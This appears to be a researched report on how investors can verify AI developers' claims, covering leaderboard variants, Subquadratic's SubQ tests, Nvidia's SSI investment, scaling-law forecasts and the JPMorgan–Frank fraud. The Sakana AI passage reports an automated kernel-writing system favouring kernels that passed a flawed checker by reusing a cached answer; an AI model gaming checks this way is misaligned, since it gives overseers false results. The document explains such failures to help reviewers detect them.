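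A developer can also submit a different version of its model to a public ranking than the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A note in the announcement acknowledged that the entry was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. People could not download that version. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own rules. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

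"The Leaderboard Illusion", a study of the Chatbot Arena ranking, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the highest-scoring one about two standard errors above its true score. A reviewer should therefore test the version the developer intends to sell, and test it only once.

### SubQ and the Appen tests

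Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, is an unusually well-documented case because it made a surprising claim, hired an outside company to test it and later opened a model to the public. The claim was about attention, the step in which a language model works out how the parts of a text relate to each other. Models usually use dense attention, which compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Subquadratic said its method picks out the comparisons that matter and skips the rest, so doubling the text only doubles the work.

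Subquadratic launched its first model, SubQ, on May 5, 2026. *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model* reports the company's claims that SubQ used almost 1,000 times less attention compute at 12 million tokens and that its scores rivaled the leading models' on two long-text benchmarks and one coding benchmark. The company ran each benchmark once. It also claimed that running a long-text benchmark cost $8 on SubQ and about $2,600 on Anthropic's Claude Opus, but it had published no prices. The commentator Dan McAteer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer "or it's AI Theranos". Only a few people could use the model.

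*Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* lists earlier designs that attracted similar claims, including Mamba and DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Critics argued that practical versions only reduced compute by a constant factor, so a model might use a third as much compute at every text length, but doubling the text would still quadruple the compute needed.

Subquadratic hired Appen, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, to evaluate the models. Appen published one set of results in May and another in June, on different models.

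#### The speed result

The May results are the stronger of the two on the central claim. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, compared Subquadratic's attention code with FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for dense attention, on an NVIDIA B200 chip. At a million tokens, Subquadratic's code took 0.381 seconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, about 56 times as long. Each time is the average of five runs after three warm-up runs. When the text was eight times longer, Subquadratic's code took 7.95 times as long, almost exactly in proportion.

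Appen reviewed the code for the key algorithm and ran the two programs side by side, so this was much more than a demonstration. The results are good evidence that Subquadratic has attention code whose compute grows in proportion to input length, up to a million tokens. Will Depue, a former OpenAI engineer, had objected at launch that the company's scaling claims seemed inconsistent with its speed figures, but the later measurements support the company on this point.

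But the 56-fold speedup is for attention, and a model does other work too. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues' *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* gives its own 56-fold figure explicitly for a single attention layer. If attention took 90% of a model's running time, a 56-fold speedup in attention would make the whole model about 8.6 times faster. If it took 99%, the model would be about 36 times faster. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* mistakenly reported that SubQ itself ran 56 times faster.

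Comparing against FlashAttention-2 also makes the speedup look larger, because that program dates from 2023, before the B200 existed. Dividing Appen's count of operations by its timing shows that FlashAttention-2 reached about a fifth of the chip's rated speed, whereas newer versions written for the B200 can reach around 70%. Subquadratic's advantage over one of those would probably be nearer 15-fold. Its own code used no larger a share of the chip's rated speed than FlashAttention-2 did, so it may have room to improve as well. Appen's other efficiency figure, 62.8 times fewer operations at a million tokens, doesn't depend on how well either program was tuned.

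A reviewer would also want to ask about the company's own figures. Ramirez and colleagues give a figure of 252 quadrillion operations for one layer of dense attention at a million tokens, and separately report that FlashAttention-2 took 54 seconds on an H100, an older NVIDIA chip. Completing that many operations in 54 seconds would require nearly five times the chip's rated speed, so the two figures must come from different set-ups. There may be an innocent reason for the difference, but an investor should hear the company's explanation.

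#### Retrieval and coding

The June tests covered a newer model, SubQ 1.1 Small. In *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) hid one fact in a long text and asked the model to return it. The model succeeded in all 50 attempts at 1 million tokens and all 50 at 2 million. At 6 million and 12 million tokens, it succeeded in 49 out of 50 attempts (98%), which supports a true success rate above about 91%.

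Those last two results came from what Appen calls the "nano variant" of the model. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) attributes them to SubQ 1.1 Small and also states that Appen verified the results. The two names may refer to the same model, but a buyer who wants one model that can both handle 12 million tokens and write good code would need to know whether the same weights did both.

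Finding one fact is also the easiest form of the task. In Appen's May tests, an earlier model found a single hidden fact every time at 128,000 tokens but scored 68% on the hardest version with several similar keys. Ramirez and colleagues report 99.12% for the newer model on the full set of 13 tasks at that length, a large improvement.

SubQ's best-known coding result is 89.7% on a benchmark called LiveCodeBench. Appen gave the model four attempts at each of 1,055 programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 22%, if only one attempt at each solved problem was correct. It is probably much higher, because models tend to solve an easy problem every time and a very hard one never. Subquadratic used the four-attempt measure for its competitors too, and listed GPT-5.5 at 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88.9%.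 With 1,055 problems, sampling error is nearly two points either way, so the result shows that SubQ is close to those models but not that SubQ beats Sonnet.

Leakage is a bigger worry. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani present LiveCodeBench as resistant to it because its makers keep adding new problems and testers can leave out the old ones. But Appen seems to have left none out, since 1,055 is the size of the benchmark's entire sixth release. The newest problems in that release date from April 2025, more than a year before the test. A reviewer could have run a better test with fifty unpublished problems, despite the smaller sample.

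A third benchmark, MRCR, shows how a correctly measured score can mislead. It asks a model to find several related items in a long text. At launch the company reported 83% for a research version and 65.9% for the production model. Six days later Appen reported 86.2% on its hardest tier, possibly with another version or a different part of the test. By June the company no longer included MRCR in its headline results. Ramirez and colleagues explain that versions of the model with high MRCR scores often felt worse to use, and that raising the score sometimes made the model worse at the work they cared about.

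#### What the tests left open

Subquadratic's most valuable claim is that one model is both efficient and good, but Appen tested efficiency and quality separately. It scored the models through an interface, without access to their weights, and examined and timed the attention code on its own. These tests don't show that the model that earned the scores was running the code Appen timed. That model could have used dense attention in some of its layers, for example, with no visible difference in the scores. Nothing suggests that Subquadratic did this.

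The tests also could not show how much of the model's ability came from Subquadratic's work. Depue guessed at launch that SubQ was a modified version of an existing open-weight model, and Alex Whedon, a co-founder, confirmed that the company had started from such weights because of its limited funding. The technical report describes replacing the original model's dense attention and then training further on long texts, which Subquadratic says totaled about a trillion tokens. It does not name the original model or give its scores, although comparing the two models would have been the most useful comparison available and would have cost very little. Without those scores, nobody can tell whether the new attention preserved, slightly damaged or improved the model's coding and scientific ability.

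Subquadratic also commissioned the tests. Appen signed a statement of independence, and there is no sign that it skewed its results, but a company that hires its own tester can influence which tests the public sees. In June, Depue thought the company might have built something "real and useful" but had not shown that it had solved the attention problem, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. The suspicion that SubQ was a fraud like Theranos had become hard to sustain once an outside company had read the code and timed it.

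#### Since June

On December 2, 2026, Subquadratic opened a new model, Savant, to the public. Savant accepts up to 4 million tokens, whereas the company had offered 12 million in May. Whedon said customers needed time to get used to such long inputs before the company expanded further (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*).

Since the release, anyone with an account can test much of the earlier argument. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* page lists a named version of the model and a price of $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, the input for a benchmark of 13 tasks, with 100 samples per task and 131,072 tokens per sample, would cost about $17, so the $8 claimed in May looks plausible, at least as a price.

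The new timings are more informative because they cover the whole system. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the first token of an answer arrives after 10.28 seconds with a million tokens of input and after 45 seconds with 4 million. Four times the input takes 4.4 times as long, but would take nearly 16 times as long if dense attention dominated the running time. A customer can repeat this measurement for a few dollars, although a company could in principle keep the times down by assigning more chips to longer requests.

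Savant's published quality scores are good but not the best. It scores 66.4% on a software engineering benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 71%, and 52.2% on a financial benchmark, where Sonnet scores 64.8%. Subquadratic's *Partnering with LayerLens* also announces an outside evaluation that will publish results for individual questions, which would let readers find errors that an overall percentage doesn't show.

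### Interface, premises or weights

How much a test can rule out depends on where the model runs and who controls the machine. The middle column below applies when the reviewer's own engineer can inspect the servers and disconnect them from the internet.

| What the reviewer wants to rule out | Through an interface | On the developer's premises | With a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden people writing the answers | Mostly, if long answers arrive fast | Yes | Yes |
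| Another company's online model | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of somebody's open weights | No | Only if the engineer may compare the files | Often, by comparing the files |
| A change of version during the test | Only an obvious change | Yes, by comparing hashes | Yes |
| Staff reading the tasks | No | Yes, if the reviewer controls the logs | Yes |
| False claims about running speed and cost | Can measure only delay and price | Yes, on chips the engineer has identified | Yes, on the reviewer's own chips |
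| Test questions leaked into training | Only with fresh tasks | Only with fresh tasks | Only with fresh tasks |

Testing through an interface is enough when the investor cares only about whether a service works. It is a poor basis for paying a high price for the developer's own technology, because a company could pass even an excellent test by renting someone else's model. To look for signs of this, a reviewer can send the same strange inputs to the interface and to well-known models and compare the replies, since models differ in how they divide text into tokens and in the odd mistakes they make. A match is a reason for suspicion, but a developer who expects the check can disguise the source.

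Having the weights gives the reviewer the most freedom, but few developers of valuable models will hand them over. A leak could destroy the developer's business, and a non-disclosure agreement wouldn't restore it. The reviewer also needs suitable servers and someone who can run an unfamiliar model properly, since a badly configured model performs worse than it should. Even then, the weights don't include any tools or hidden instructions that the finished product uses.

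A visit to the premises is usually the best compromise. The developer keeps the weights, and the reviewer brings the tasks on a drive, watches an engineer load the model, records its hash and disconnects the servers from the network. This takes a day or two for a model of ordinary size. In May, such a visit would have let Appen time the complete SubQ model on known chips and check that the model was running the attention code Appen had reviewed.

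## Expert review of unpublished research

When a developer has promising research but no finished model to test, the reviewer has to judge the code, the results of past experiments and the plans for larger ones. Usually a machine learning expert reads this material under a non-disclosure agreement and questions the people who produced it.

### What an expert can learn by reading

Reading is a good way to find out whether an idea makes sense. An expert can follow the mathematics, check that the code does what the researchers describe, and compare numbers that should be consistent. For example, simple arithmetic was enough to show that two of SubQ's figures for dense attention were inconsistent.

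An expert who knows the literature can usually tell whether a method has already been published, perhaps under another name. Finding out whether OpenAI or Google tried it privately and gave up is much harder, because most of the people who know have signed confidentiality agreements.

A reviewer can judge a team's competence by how it runs routine experiments. Careful researchers keep test data out of the training data and give the standard method as much tuning and compute as their own. A good reviewer looks for lapses in both, and also asks what the team expected before an experiment and what it did when the result was disappointing. People who did the work can discuss this at length, which would be hard for anyone else.

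Reviewers can't tell from reading alone whether the code produced the reported numbers or would produce them again. Two training runs with identical settings but different random starting weights get slightly different scores. Suppose that scores on some test vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If a new method makes no difference, one run of it will still beat one run of the standard method by half a point or more 19% of the time. A team that tries ten useless ideas, each against a fresh run of the standard method, has an 88% chance of finding at least one that looks this good. The team may honestly believe that the idea works. The simple remedy is to do more runs. Comparing the averages of ten runs of each method reduces the 19% to about 0.3%.

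### Sakana AI's speed-ups

In February 2025 the Tokyo laboratory Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on Nvidia chips. Sakana reported that many of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. It published a paper and the kernels.

Within about a day, outsiders who ran the code found problems. One user found that a kernel that was supposed to be far faster than the standard version was about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given very different results, which should have made the team stop and think.

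The fault was in the program that checked the kernels. It ran the standard version first, which could leave the correct answer in the chip's memory. A new kernel could then reuse that answer and pass the check without computing it. Sakana's system generated kernels and selected them by measured speed, so it favored the ones that exploited the fault. The company acknowledged the problem and said it would revise the paper.

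Sakana almost certainly believed its own numbers, since a company trying to deceive people would be very unlikely to publish its code. Nvidia had invested in Sakana the year before, and the kernels were for Nvidia's chips, but there is no public evidence that Nvidia's engineers had checked the work.

Publication helped catch errors mainly because many people examined the work. If each expert who reads some code has an independent 5% chance of noticing an error, three reviewers have a 14% chance of catching it, and a hundred have a 99% chance. A developer that keeps its research secret loses this protection, even if everyone involved is honest.

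### Changing one setting

A small team of reviewers can make up for some of this by picking an experiment from the developer's full list, changing one setting, and watching it run from start to finish.

The experiment has to be small enough to finish during the visit. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their rated speed, would finish in a little over ten hours. The reviewer needs one run with the new method and one with the standard method, so two servers could finish both overnight.

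The reviewer chooses a change to the experiment, such as using different training text, doubling the length of training, or switching off the component that the researchers credit for the improvement. The researchers write down what they expect the change to do before an engineer runs the training with and without it. Both runs start from a clean copy of the code and use random seeds that the reviewer chose. The reviewer then scores the finished models on data brought from outside.

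Rerunning an old experiment with a changed setting is much more useful than repeating it exactly. In an exact repeat, a dishonest company could replay stored results, and an honest mistake in the code would happen again. Changing a setting makes the stored results useless. Switching off the component credited with an improvement is particularly revealing, because if the improvement remains, it came from somewhere else. In Sakana's case, running the new kernel before the standard one would have been enough to reveal the problem, because there would have been no correct answer in memory to reuse.

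Suppose the predicted result would appear 90% of the time if the researchers are right about their method and 3% of the time if they are wrong. Observing that result gives a likelihood ratio of 30, which exceeds the rough standard of 20 for verification. The reviewer has then verified that the method works at the tested size and on the tested data.

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold the full list of experiments. It shows what a laboratory tried and which ideas failed, and that may be more valuable to a competitor than the code. A developer that refuses could still let the reviewer choose from a shorter list, but the developer would again be selecting which work the reviewer could examine.

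### Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence

Investors in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had to judge unpublished research. SSI raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in September 2024, three months after its founding (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*). By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Even investors had seen little of the research, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. Israel Hayom (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sutskever had told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb".

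Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already invested in SSI by then, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025). So Nvidia had invested once when investors reportedly knew little about SSI's work.

Nvidia invested again on July 27, 2026, this time after the "rare access". One person briefed on the deal told Reuters journalist Deepa Seetharaman that Nvidia invested $5 billion, and two said the deal came together within weeks. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at about $8 billion and its staff at roughly 50.

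Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) called the investment "something of a public validation" of SSI. Concluding that the research must work because Nvidia looked at it and then invested requires several premises, and very little is public about most of them.

| Premise | What is public |
|---|---|
| People able to judge the research examined it | Nvidia employs such people but has not named the reviewers |
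| They saw a fair sample of it, including failures | Nvidia had "rare access", but neither company has described what it covered |
| They checked results by running something | Nothing |
| They concluded that the research works | Nvidia has announced no conclusion |
| Nvidia invested because of that conclusion | Nvidia invested "after" getting access, and it also gained a customer |
| Success in small experiments will carry over to much larger ones | Sutskever believes the research is "worthy of scaling up" |

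In the joint announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs, beginning with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and looked forward to new ones, but he did not comment on the research Nvidia had just seen. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia had credited SSI with significant research milestones, but the announcement mentions none.

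#### What Nvidia gains if the research fails

Nvidia could profit from the deal even if the research comes to nothing. SSI had mainly been using Google's chips, Reuters reported in 2025, so the deal won Nvidia a prominent customer from Google. Globes expects SSI to spend the money on Nvidia's processors (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

Axios gives Nvidia's profit margin as 75%. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia had chips to spare, supplying it would cost Nvidia about $1.25 billion, and Nvidia would still own its shares in SSI. If other customers would have bought the same chips at full price, the investment would cost Nvidia the full $5 billion in lost sales. Even that is about a thousandth of Nvidia's market value.

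NVIDIA has made similar arrangements with other developers. It announced an investment in Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, and a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of NVIDIA systems there. In a letter of intent with OpenAI, NVIDIA (2025) planned to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed NVIDIA hardware. These companies compete with one another and don't all have the same research plans, so an investor that backs so many of them may be betting on demand for chips more than on any one laboratory's ideas.

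How much confidence the investment shows also depends on its terms. 陈 (2026) notes in *50亿美元砸向AI初创企业*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that commitments of this size usually depend on the start-up reaching certain milestones. If this one does, Nvidia could stop paying if the research disappoints, so it would have needed less confidence to make the commitment. Neither company has disclosed such a condition.

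#### The founder's record

Sutskever's record could explain the investment almost by itself. He helped create AlexNet, sequence-to-sequence learning and the GPT models, and few people have been right so early about so much of modern AI. Investors valued SSI at $5 billion when it was three months old and can't have had many results to show them.

A record like Sutskever's is a good reason to take an unusual idea seriously. It is weaker evidence about a particular result, since excellent researchers have many ideas that fail, and most of those failures never become public. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and said of what should replace them, "The 'It' we don't know how to build". In July 2026 he said he had research worth scaling up. That would fit either a breakthrough at SSI in the intervening months or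 a direction that looked good enough to try.

#### The case for trusting Nvidia's judgment

Nvidia's investment in SSI may still count as evidence in favor of SSI's research. Nvidia trains its own models, and its engineers help many of the leading laboratories run their training, so they know how fast a given run should go and what its records usually look like. Few venture funds could assemble a team with that experience. Nvidia's engineers would probably notice an impossible speed or a badly chosen comparison. Nvidia also had money at stake, and it could have sold chips to SSI without buying shares in it.

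Nvidia could have presented the deal as a partnership on computing without mentioning the research. As a listed company, it takes a legal risk if it misstates a fact in an announcement to investors, so it almost certainly did get access. A few weeks would also have been long enough to rerun several small experiments.

But being skilled with chips doesn't make someone skilled at judging a new way of learning. SSI also had reason to be careful about what it showed Nvidia, because Nvidia works closely with SSI's competitors, and an engineer who has seen a secret method can't forget it when advising another customer. The announcement also described joint work on Nvidia's future chips, so some of the access may have concerned what hardware SSI needs.

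How much Nvidia's investment should raise confidence in SSI's research depends on Nvidia's motives, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an outsider gave the research a 20% chance of working at scale before the announcement, since most new research directions fail, and thought Nvidia was 90% likely to invest if the research was going to work. A skeptic might think Nvidia was 60% likely to invest even if the research was going to fail, to win the customer and back the founder. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the outsider's estimate rises from 20% to 27%. Someone who trusts the engineers might replace the 60% with 20%, which gives a ratio of 4.5 and raises the estimate only to 53%. The skeptic's figure seems closer, because Nvidia had already invested once without this access.

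#### Since August 2026

For a few days in August, it seemed the public would be able to judge for itself. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company's first model was coming that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, said he had access to an unnamed new model and called it the most important release of the year. Like some others, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) took that model to be SSI's.

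FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product or paper and given no public demonstration as of November 26, 2026, after further rumors in October had also led to no release.

This silence is weak evidence about the quality of the research. SSI had said from the start that it would not release products before superintelligence, although Sutskever told Patel he had come to see more value in showing AI to the public gradually. The extra computing power was also due to arrive over twelve months, so a large run may not have started yet. The episode is better evidence about enthusiastic investors, who own shares in the company and make forecasts that outsiders can't check.

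### How often experts agree

Even well-qualified experts with full access can be wrong about research, and they often disagree with each other. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent 882 submitted papers to two separate committees without telling the reviewers which papers they were. The committees reached different decisions on about 23% of them, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

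If two committees had each accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them. The reviewers' expertise therefore removed only about a third of that disagreement.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) ran an earlier version of the experiment in 2014 and later tracked how often the papers were cited. Reviewers' quality scores had no correlation with citations among the papers the conference accepted, but correlated somewhat among those it rejected. Reviewers seemed to be better at recognizing weak work than at picking out the best of the good work. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but an investor should probably give more weight to an expert's warning that research is bad than to an assurance that it is exceptional.

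Conference reviewers have only a few hours for each paper, usually don't run the code, and have to decide whether a result is important enough as well as correct. A reviewer who spends a week inside a company and can question its researchers should do better. But that reviewer sees only one company's work, meets a persuasive founder, and knows that the client wants to invest.

Suppose an expert's verdict on a claim is right 75% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A favorable verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3, which would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 75%, still far short of verification. Three favorable verdicts would have a combined ratio of 27 if the experts were independent, but experts who have all read the same selected results are not independent, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied.

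### Predicting large runs from small ones

Claims about scaling are the hardest for an expert to judge, because no experiment the reviewer can afford will settle them. Researchers therefore train a series of small models and fit a curve to the results. A common form is:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's loss, and C is the compute used to train it. E is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. A and α are fitted to the small runs, and a larger α means the loss falls toward E faster.

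Small training runs can be used to predict the results of much larger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, so he knows the method well. But OpenAI was scaling up a kind of model that it and others had already trained at many sizes, and a laboratory with a new kind of method has much less experience to draw on.

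The small runs may not determine the curve. In the invented example below, a curve with no floor (L = 3 × C^(−0.045)) and a curve with a floor of 1.7 (L = 1.7 + 1.3 × C^(−0.119)) fit the three small runs almost equally well.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (small run) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 (small run) | 2.70 | 2.69 |
| 100 (small run) | 2.44 | 2.45 |
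| 1,000 (prediction) | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 (prediction) | 1.98 | 2.13 |
| 100,000 (prediction) | 1.79 | 2.03 |

On the small runs the curves differ by only about 0.01, and slightly better tuning of one run could hide that. The later differences also look small, but closing them would take much more compute. If the curve with the floor is correct, reaching the loss that the other curve predicts for 1,000 units of compute would take about 3,000 units. Reaching the loss predicted for 10,000 units would take about 377,000, or 38 times as much.

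Skilled researchers have made large errors of this sort. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that someone with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers of several very large models followed similar advice. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and used about the same compute. Hoffmann's team attributed the earlier error mainly to a training setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run. Later researchers also blamed how Kaplan's team had counted the weights of small models. An expert reading the 2020 paper would have found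 careful work and a very good fit.

A new method can also beat the standard one in small models but do worse in large ones. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani et al., 2022) compared ten designs at a range of sizes and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. If a new method starts ahead but improves more slowly with size, the standard method eventually overtakes it. A reviewer should therefore ask for results from both methods across a range of model sizes, with equal tuning, and check whether the gap grows or shrinks as size increases.

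A reviewer can also test the developer's forecasts before the deal closes by asking for all the training runs except the largest, fitting a curve to them, and writing down a prediction for the one left out. If the prediction closely matches the actual result, the curve has held over that range. A match can't rule out a change at larger scales, where the developer might run short of good data or training might become unstable.

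For SSI, a tenfold increase in compute, the step from 100 to 1,000 in the table, might be a fairly short extrapolation. But a laboratory usually divides its chips among many experiments, so its largest run so far may have used a small part of the total. If SSI now puts most of its chips into a single run, the increase could be a hundredfold or more.

It is also unclear what SSI's curve would measure. Loss on text resembling the training data is easy to compute, and the formula above describes it well. Sutskever told Patel that a lot depends on "reliable generalization", meaning that a model performs well in situations unlike those it trained on. A model's loss could fall smoothly without its generalization improving much. SSI may have devised its own measure of generalization, but the reviewer would first have to decide whether it measures the right thing, and would have no record from other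 laboratories of how it changes with scale.

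## Documents in the data room

A reviewer needs paperwork to learn whether a developer had the right to use its training data, who can copy its weights or what went wrong last year, because these facts can't be found in its code or experiments. Most of the paperwork arrives through the data room.

UT Ventures' checklist includes the sources and licences for the training data, a model card (a short description of what a model does, what it was trained on and how it fails), logs of errors and corrections, and a history of security incidents. Katten adds the contracts in which employees assign their inventions to the company, and any university or grant terms that restrict what a new owner may do with the research.

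| Document | Kind of claim it bears on | Who else may hold a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | What a model can do now | The testing firm, if there was one |
| Data licences | Whose model it is | The owner of the data |
| Cloud contracts | What resources the developer used | The cloud provider and the bank |
| Security certificates | What the company does inside | The audit firm |
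| Safety policies | What the company does inside, and what it will do later | Usually nobody |
| Incident records | What the company does inside | Affected customers or suppliers |
| Board minutes | Most kinds, including how scaling is going | Directors and outside lawyers |

Board minutes can be the most revealing of these documents, though lawyers tend to keep them bland. Directors will have asked whether last quarter's large training run worked, and someone wrote down the answer before the fundraising began, whereas a data room summary is written for investors.

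If a developer has released nothing, its bank, its cloud provider and whoever sold it data hold most of the matching records.

### Authentic, accurate and complete

A document is authentic if the person or organisation named on it produced it at the stated time and nobody has altered it since. It is accurate if its contents are true. A set of documents is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the reader's conclusion.

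If a developer shows the reviewer a licence to train on a newspaper's archive, the reviewer can ask the newspaper whether it signed the licence, when, for which articles and for how much money. The answers show whether the licence is authentic and its terms are accurate. But the newspaper doesn't know whether the developer also copied other archives without permission.

The reviewer has to contact the outside party directly, using an address that didn't come from the developer. In June 2020 the payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly in trust accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. The two banks named in its documents said the documents were false and Wirecard had never been their customer. For years, its auditors had accepted papers from Wirecard and a trustee.

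Outside parties can also have a stake in the deal. A cloud provider, for example, may hope to sell the developer more computing, although it would take a serious legal risk by confirming a false bill in writing.

Omission is the hardest fault to detect because the reviewer has no document to start from. If a developer had twelve security incidents last year and put nine reports in the data room, all nine may be authentic and accurate. To find the other three, the reviewer has to take a different list and check whether its entries appear in the data room. Bank statements are a good list for finding undisclosed contracts, since a contract usually involves a payment.

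A second list of incidents also allows a rough estimate of how many are missing, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose engineers, interviewed separately, recall eight incidents, and six of those are among the nine in the data room. The data room then seems to hold about three-quarters of all incidents, which suggests a total of 9 × 8 / 6 = 12. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, so it fails if the company has coached its engineers. Large incidents are also likely to be on both lists, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

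### JPMorgan and Frank

JPMorgan Chase's purchase of the start-up Frank had nothing to do with AI, but court records show in unusual detail how a document check can fail. Charlie Javice founded Frank in 2017 to help students fill out the US government's application for financial aid. The best account is Judge Alvin Hellerstein's opinion after the trial, which appears in full in Frank on Fraud's *Headed To Jail. Judge Denies Charlie Javice’s Bid to Overturn Fraud Conviction* (2025). (The blog has no connection with the company.)

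When JPMorgan considered buying Frank in July 2021, the data room contained a spreadsheet that listed 4,265,085 students as having started an application through the site. Starting an application required an account, and Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, told the bank that every user had provided a name, an email address and a phone number. Only about 300,000 people had accounts. The larger figure was the number of visitors to Frank's website that Google Analytics had counted by February. The spreadsheet was authentic, since Javice had created it herself, but it greatly overstated the number of users.

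#### The request for proof

JPMorgan asked for proof. Javice refused to hand over customers' personal details, citing privacy, and on August 1 the bank proposed that Acxiom, a data company, examine the list instead. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Complaint* (2022), from its later lawsuit, the first item in the template for Acxiom's report was the number of "UNIQUE customer accounts."

Javice asked Frank's chief engineer to generate a list of four million users, and he refused. She then hired a statistics professor, who used Frank's 293,193 real accounts as a model for more than four million invented ones. JPMorgan Chase alleges that she told him the real accounts were a sample from a genuine list of more than four million. Javice asked the professor whether invented email addresses would "look real with an eye check", and he replied that they would look fake. The file contained codes in place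 of email and street addresses, supposedly to protect privacy.

Acxiom received the file on August 5 and reported the same day that it contained 4,265,085 records, each with a first name, last name, email address and phone number. If the email column held codes, as JPMorgan alleges, Acxiom's report can only have meant that the cells in that column were not empty.

Acxiom counted correctly, but it would have reached the same count whether or not the students existed. One of its executives testified that JPMorgan had twice declined to verify the user numbers, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Chose Not to Verify Javice's User Data, Witness Says* (2025). The exercise cost $1,695, about 0.001% of the purchase price. Van Voris and Levitt (2025) reported in *JPMorgan set to relive 'huge mistake' at Javice fraud trial* that an expert paid by the defence called it "surprisingly limited", a description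 that is hard to dispute despite the expert's paid role.

If Frank had mistakenly counted visitors as customers, the check would have exposed the error because Frank would have had no records to send. But it did not protect against fabricated records, which Javice spent $18,000 to create.

#### Checks that would have worked

JPMorgan could have run better checks for little more money. Acxiom could have called twenty people on the list. The bank could have asked for read-only access to Frank's Google Analytics account, which, according to the bank, showed only 4.25 million visits. Javice's figure could be true only if every visit had produced a new customer.

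The match was also suspiciously exact. Jurors saw a text message in which Javice told a JPMorgan executive, "Exact count match as expected" (American Banker's *JPMorgan thought BofA wanted to buy Javice's firm, banker says*). But the spreadsheet was dated June 24, six weeks earlier. Javice had claimed about 1.4 million new customers in 2020, and at that rate Frank would have gained another 160,000 in those six weeks. An exact match suggests that the list was created to fit the spreadsheet's count, unless Frank had taken both figures from the same old copy of its database.

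#### The verdict and the appeal

JPMorgan agreed on August 8, 2021 to pay $175 million for Frank. In July 2022 it sent a marketing email to people it thought were Frank's customers, and only 28% of the messages arrived, compared with the usual 98%. By then Javice had given the bank another false list, based on student data that Frank had bought.

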